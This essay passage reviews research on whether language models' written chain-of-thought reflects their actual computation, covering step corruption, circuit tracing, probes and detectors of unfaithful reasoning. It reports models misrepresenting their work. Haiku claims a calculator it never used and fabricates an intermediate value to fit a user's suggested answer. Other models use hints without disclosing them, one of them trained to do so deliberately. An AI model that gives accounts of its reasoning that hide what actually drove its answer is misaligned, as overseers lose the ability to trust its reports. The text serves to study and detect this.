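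Kudo and colleagues came close to this design in their arithmetic study, but they copied whole activations at the written equations, which changed the written and hidden values together. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed only the text. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) locates the layers where written reasoning affects the answer and identifies cases where the answer bypasses it. It also reports that a model's outward behaviour can mislead researchers about whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

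The hidden state at a reasoning token may also have little to do with the word written there. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to solve two hard algorithmic tasks with rows of dots in place of written steps. The models solved problems they couldn't solve when they answered immediately, so they must have used the extra positions for computation. They needed special training to do this, and the assistant model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 gained nothing from dots. Still, deleting a step removes positions the model could use for computation along with the words. An experimenter can remove only the words by replacing the step with the same number of dots.

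### Corrupting one written step

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) changed the text one step at a time to find out which steps mattered. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems each from Dyck-n, PrOntoQA and GSM8K. In Dyck-n, the model reads a string of brackets, tracks how many are open and supplies the next closing bracket. In PrOntoQA, it decides whether a statement follows from rules about invented categories.

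The corruptions were small. "Stack depth is 2" became "stack depth is 1", "every wumpus is a zumpus" became "no wumpus is a zumpus", and "15 × 2 = 30" became "15 × 2 = 32". The researchers rejected edits that changed the length by more than two tokens or made the text much less probable to the model. They then deleted everything after the corrupted step and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer.

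Their measure starts from the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. It takes the correct answer's logit minus that of its closest rival, divided by $S$, the typical spread of the model's logits:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{correct}} - \ell_{\text{rival}}}{S}, \qquad \mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

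Normalised logit difference decay (NLDD) is the percentage of the correct answer's logit lead that is lost when the chain is corrupted. If the correct answer leads by 2 with the clean chain and by 0.5 with the corrupted one, the NLDD is 75. If the corrupted chain instead puts the rival answer ahead by 1, the NLDD is 150. If it increases the correct answer's lead to 3, the NLDD is −50.

The table gives the average NLDD, the accuracy of a linear probe described below, and the step where corruption had the greatest effect.

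| Task and model | Model's accuracy | NLDD | Probe accuracy | Step with greatest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-n, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% | 0.6 | 74.9% | 11 of 12 |
| Dyck-n, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 47.2% | 8.0 | 81.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Dyck-n, Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 12.4 | 82.0% | 9 of 12 |
| PrOntoQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 20.6 | 91.8% | 16 of 16 |
| PrOntoQA, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100% | 84.3 | 91.7% | 16 of 16 |
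| PrOntoQA, Gemma 2 9B | 99.0% | −52.5 | 91.7% | 11 of 16 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 96.7 | 71.2% | 6 of 8 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100% | 96.1 | 81.8% | 5 of 8 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 61.5 | 74.2% | 6 of 8 |

On GSM8K, corrupting a step removed almost all of Llama's and DeepSeek's lead for the correct answer. Ye and colleagues interpret this as reliance on the written steps, but some of the effect must come from deleting the next step. In the running example, the complete chain includes "B = 7 + 5 = 12", so the model can copy the 12. If the researcher changes "7" to "8" and deletes the next step, the model has to do the last addition itself, and its confidence in 12 would probably fall even if the 7 were unchanged. Cutting the chain at the same place without corrupting anything would measure the effect of the deletion separately.

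Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score is also ambiguous, since a step may have little effect either because the model doesn't rely on it or because the earlier steps already contain enough to reach the answer.

### Where corruption stops mattering

Ye and colleagues define the reasoning horizon as the step, excluding the first, with the greatest average effect. They place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps have little effect or even a harmful one. If so, developers could cut the last 15% to 30% of a chain without losing much.

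Their own table gives weaker support for this. Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. On PrOntoQA, two models had their greatest effect at the very last step, so there was no later text that could go unused. The definition always produces a horizon, just as Scalena and colleagues' definition always produces a commitment boundary, so finding one isn't evidence of a general limit. I think the result is better evidence that corruption near the end often has a large effect, perhaps because the model takes its answer from the nearest relevant statement.

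Corrupting Gemma's reasoning on PrOntoQA made the model more confident in the correct answer. Its average NLDD fell from −22.9 at the horizon to −120.2 beyond it. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma already has the answer and that its written reasoning interferes with producing it.

But a model that ignored the text would score near zero. Gemma's confidence changed considerably, so the corrupted text clearly influenced it, though not in the expected direction, possibly because the corruption introduced a "no". If "false" was usually the right answer, a negative statement just before the answer could have made the model more confident for a superficial reason. Reporting results separately for true and false questions would help settle this.

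### Readable information and influence

The linear probes predicted the number of open brackets in Dyck-n, the final truth value in PrOntoQA, and the type of operation, such as addition or multiplication, in GSM8K. The researchers took activations from the end of each written step and reported the probes' accuracy on a held-out fifth of the data.

Probe accuracy had little to do with how much the written steps influenced the answer. On PrOntoQA, probe accuracy was about 92% in all three models, while NLDD, which measures that influence, ranged from −52.5 to 84.3. On Dyck-n, a probe could read the bracket depth from Llama's hidden state about 75% of the time, yet corrupting the written depth had almost no effect on the answer.

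It's less clear that the probes found hidden knowledge. In Dyck-n, a step ends with a phrase such as "depth 2", so a probe at the end of that step may only be reading the number just written. In GSM8K, the operation often appears in the text as a symbol. Three models also reached almost identical accuracy on PrOntoQA, which would happen if every probe had learned to predict the more common truth value. Ye and colleagues report no baseline that would rule this out.

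These problems also affect the "mapping gap", in which Gemma's activations contain the bracket depth but the model never gives the right bracket. There are only a few kinds of bracket, so guessing would sometimes give the right one. A score of exactly zero therefore suggests that Gemma failed to answer in the expected form. The score is also hard to reconcile with the statement that every NLDD value comes from problems the model answered correctly with the clean chain.

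The researchers also compared the clean and corrupted runs by checking whether the same pairs of activations were similar in both. This measure mostly stayed level after the horizon, and they infer that the models keep tracking the problem internally without using the result. But the similarity could also come from the text, since the two runs share the question and most of the wording.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also scores the causal contribution of individual steps. It reports that only a small subset of the steps in a chain drives the model's prediction, and that these are interleaved with "decorative" steps that have very little influence, rather than all coming first.

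### A calculation, a guess and a step worked backwards

A written step can influence the answer and still misrepresent how the model reached that answer. Suppose a user adds to the running example, "I think B is 13." The model might subtract 5 from 13 and then write "A = 8, B = 8 + 5 = 13". The written 8 may well lead to the final 13, but the model chose the 8 to fit the user's answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a case like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced the calculation through features from transcoders, a relative of SAEs. Instead of reconstructing one activation, a transcoder uses features of the input to a feed-forward network to predict the network's output, so it can take the network's place in a simplified copy of the model. This makes it possible to estimate how much one feature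 contributes to another. As Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, the estimate is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is its effect on the target per unit of strength. A feature with strength 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5.

In one problem, Haiku had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. The traced features matched its written work, with the model getting 0.8 from the square root of 64. Another problem replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't work out without a calculator. Haiku claimed to have used one and gave a value, but the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. They note that their method could have missed such a calculation.

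They then gave it the cosine problem again with a user's remark that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The trace ran from the user's 4, through features for dividing by 5, to the 0.8. (In radians, the true cosine is about 0.76, which makes the right answer 3.)

Interventions supported this account. Suppressing features along the path made the model less likely to write the 8 in "0.8" and weakened the features further along. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the cosine value the model wrote changed to fit the new answer. This is much stronger evidence than finding the features active, because the written step changed in the direction expected if the model was working backwards from the suggested answer. The evidence still comes from only a few selected prompts, and the simplified copy of the model doesn't reproduce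 everything the original does.

The example also shows why the two-route design can't show by itself whether the reasoning is faithful. If someone changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, Haiku might answer 3, and we would conclude that the answer follows the text. But the unfaithful step happened earlier, when the model chose 0.8.

### Detecting unmentioned hints

Tracing takes a lot of work for each prompt, so some researchers have tried to train detectors that recognise unfaithful reasoning from activations. In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) studied chains in which a hint had influenced the model, and found that faithfulness was to some extent linearly encoded in the middle and later layers. Steering recovered up to 46% of the cases in which a monitor would otherwise have missed the hint's influence, with side effects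 below 5%.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested how far this approach generalises. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as the opinion of a supposed Stanford professor or a tip about how the grader worked. They used a language model to judge whether each chain of thought mentioned the cue, and a linear probe to predict that judgment.

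The probe's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 on MMLU, from 0.62 to 0.94 on a set of harder reasoning tasks, and from 0.61 to 0.70 on GPQA. Probes trained on several cues or datasets together reached only 0.57 to 0.60. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the same test questions to choose the best layer. Every probe separated its training examples perfectly because the activations had more dimensions than there were examples.

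Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma 3 12B. On MMLU, it raised the share of chains that mentioned the professor from 62% to 89%, while the share of answers that followed the cue hardly changed (32% before and 35% after). Among answers that followed the cue, the share with no mention of it fell from 31% to 5%. On GPQA, with the same cue, 22% of the chains gained a mention and 16% lost one, so most of the changes cancelled out.

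When steering did work, a direction built from one cue or dataset usually worked about as well on a second as a direction built from the second. Such a direction may capture a general tendency to disclose influences, or it may be that steering in many other directions would also make the model comment on its prompt. Comparing the results with those from random directions of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

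The labels are a bigger problem. They record whether the model mentioned the cue, even on questions where the cue may have had no effect. The researchers acknowledge that mentioning a cue isn't the same as describing the computation behind the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that in some models, other tests classed as faithful more than half of the chains flagged for omitting a hint, and that models were much more likely to mention the hint when they were allowed more tokens. A detector trained on such labels may therefore learn to recognise short chains.

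### Comparing activations with traced circuits

Shen and colleagues built a detector that compares two descriptions of each chain of thought, both taken from inside Llama 3.1 8B. For the first, they trace how transcoder features at a few important tokens in each sentence affect one another, then use a small network to condense the result into a vector. For the second, they average the layer 15 activations over all the tokens in each sentence. They link the sentences in each description into a graph and call the chain unfaithful if the distance between the two graphs is large.

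The labels came from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains that people marked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer already chosen. The table compares the detector with a language model that judged the same chains by reading their text. Logic, facts, algebra and biology refer to LogiQA, TruthfulQA, AQuA and the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam.

| | Logic | Facts | Algebra | Biology |
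|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text judge, accuracy | 52.9% | 61.1% | 73.7% | 70.2% |
| Circuit detector, accuracy | 69.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Text judge, F1 | 59.4% | 67.3% | 70.3% | 69.2% |
| Circuit detector, F1 | 60.8% | 71.5% | 72.8% | 79.7% |

The detector did better every time, though its F1 score on logic was only 1.4 points higher. Transfer between tasks varied. On logic, a detector trained on factual questions reached about 90% of the F1 score of the detector trained on logic, and one trained on biology scored slightly higher than the logic detector. Most detectors transferred to or from algebra reached less than half the score of the detector trained on the target task.

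A large distance isn't independent evidence of a mismatch between the displayed reasoning and the model's computation, though Shen and colleagues present it as such a mismatch. Both descriptions come from activations, and training makes the distance small for chains labelled faithful and large for those labelled unfaithful. The distance would therefore separate the two groups on the training data no matter which feature of the chains the network had learned to use. It may still be a useful classifier.

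### Wrong answers as a shortcut

The most obvious feature for such a detector to use is whether the answer is right. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, re-examined the labels in FaithCoT-Bench and found that 69% of the chains marked unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. For its two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, their counts work out as follows:

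| | Marked faithful | Marked unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 289 | 74 |
| Wrong answer | 123 | 147 |

Labeling every wrong answer unfaithful would be correct for 436 of these 633 chains, or 69%, with an F1 score of 60%. The circuit detector scored almost exactly the same on logic. The comparison is rough because the proportions differ between datasets and models, and the detector did considerably better on the other three. Shen and colleagues don't report separate results for right and wrong answers.

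Circuits may also reveal wrong answers. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* trained a classifier on the structure of similar circuits to detect reasoning mistakes, and reports a strong signal. A circuit-based detector could score well on labels that largely coincide with mistakes by learning to find the mistakes.

Angdembay and colleagues tested detectors on right and wrong answers separately. A language model that judged the text had an AUC of 0.83 on right answers but only 0.68 on wrong ones. Simpler methods, such as removing steps or checking whether each step followed from earlier ones, did no better than chance on wrong answers. A linear probe on Llama's activations reached 0.67 on wrong answers, while a classifier that used only the text did no better than chance. In Qwen, probes reached 0.70 on right answers but showed no clear signal on wrong ones. In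 both models, probes trained on right answers didn't work on wrong ones, and vice versa.

The activations may contain information that the tested text methods miss, but no single direction for unfaithfulness has been found. The samples were small, with as few as 26 unfaithful chains in one comparison. The activations were also recorded after each chain was complete, so they may not reflect the model's state while it was reasoning.

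One of their results is directly relevant to tests that edit the text. Among right answers, removing a step changed the answer's probability by an average of 0.23 in chains marked faithful and 0.41 in chains marked post-hoc, the opposite of what we might have expected. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can really solve the problem can work out a missing step again, while one that is justifying a chosen answer may depend on the exact text. In the running example, the model that adds 3 and 4 again and answers 12 is the first kind. The human labels can't prove this explanation, because the labelers could read only the text and may have been influenced by whether the answer was right.

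### Labels that don't depend on a reader

Researchers can also produce unfaithful chains on purpose. Angdembay and colleagues instructed seven models to justify a given answer, and linear probes distinguished the resulting chains from real solutions in every model. But those probes failed on the chains that people had marked unfaithful. Being told to justify an answer seems to leave a recognisable trace that ordinary unfaithful reasoning lacks.

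They had more success with hints. They kept problems that a model got wrong, asked again with a hint towards the right answer, and selected chains that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. Probes trained on Llama's chains partly transferred to the human labels on wrong answers, with an average AUC of 0.62 across layers. A probe trained only on the questions didn't transfer, so problem difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. The hint-based labels are also imperfect. The models solved 59% of the selected problems on another attempt without a hint, so the hint may not have caused every change of answer.

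*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studies forecasting without faithfulness labels, by removing news articles from a model's input or adding distracting material. Across 1,792 cases, changes in a probe's reading correlated with changes in the model's forecast at 0.57, compared with 0.22 for changes in the written reasoning. In 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. A probe could therefore help flag changes in a forecast that don't appear in the written reasoning. But this probe had learned to predict whether an answer was correct, and it may simply follow the forecast the model is about to give.

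Nearly all of these detectors could be using the text as a shortcut. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias. Filtering out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or parts of the chain of thought, lowered the AUC by 8 to 38 points. The same filtering would be a sensible test for a detector of unfaithful reasoning. A probe for an unmentioned hint shouldn't depend on the hint's text in the prompt, since a hint can be present without affecting the answer.

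Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained Gemma 3 1B to use hints silently and write plausible reasoning that never mentions them. Its accuracy was 98% with hints and 38% without, so the hints almost certainly determine most of its answers. They then used transcoders trained on the original model to look for anomalies in the altered one. Training a model to use hints gives much more reliable labels of hint use, but a detector might learn to recognise the effects of that training rather than the use of a hint. To check, researchers could give the altered model some problems with hints and some without, and test whether the detector can tell them apart when the hint's own tokens are filtered out.
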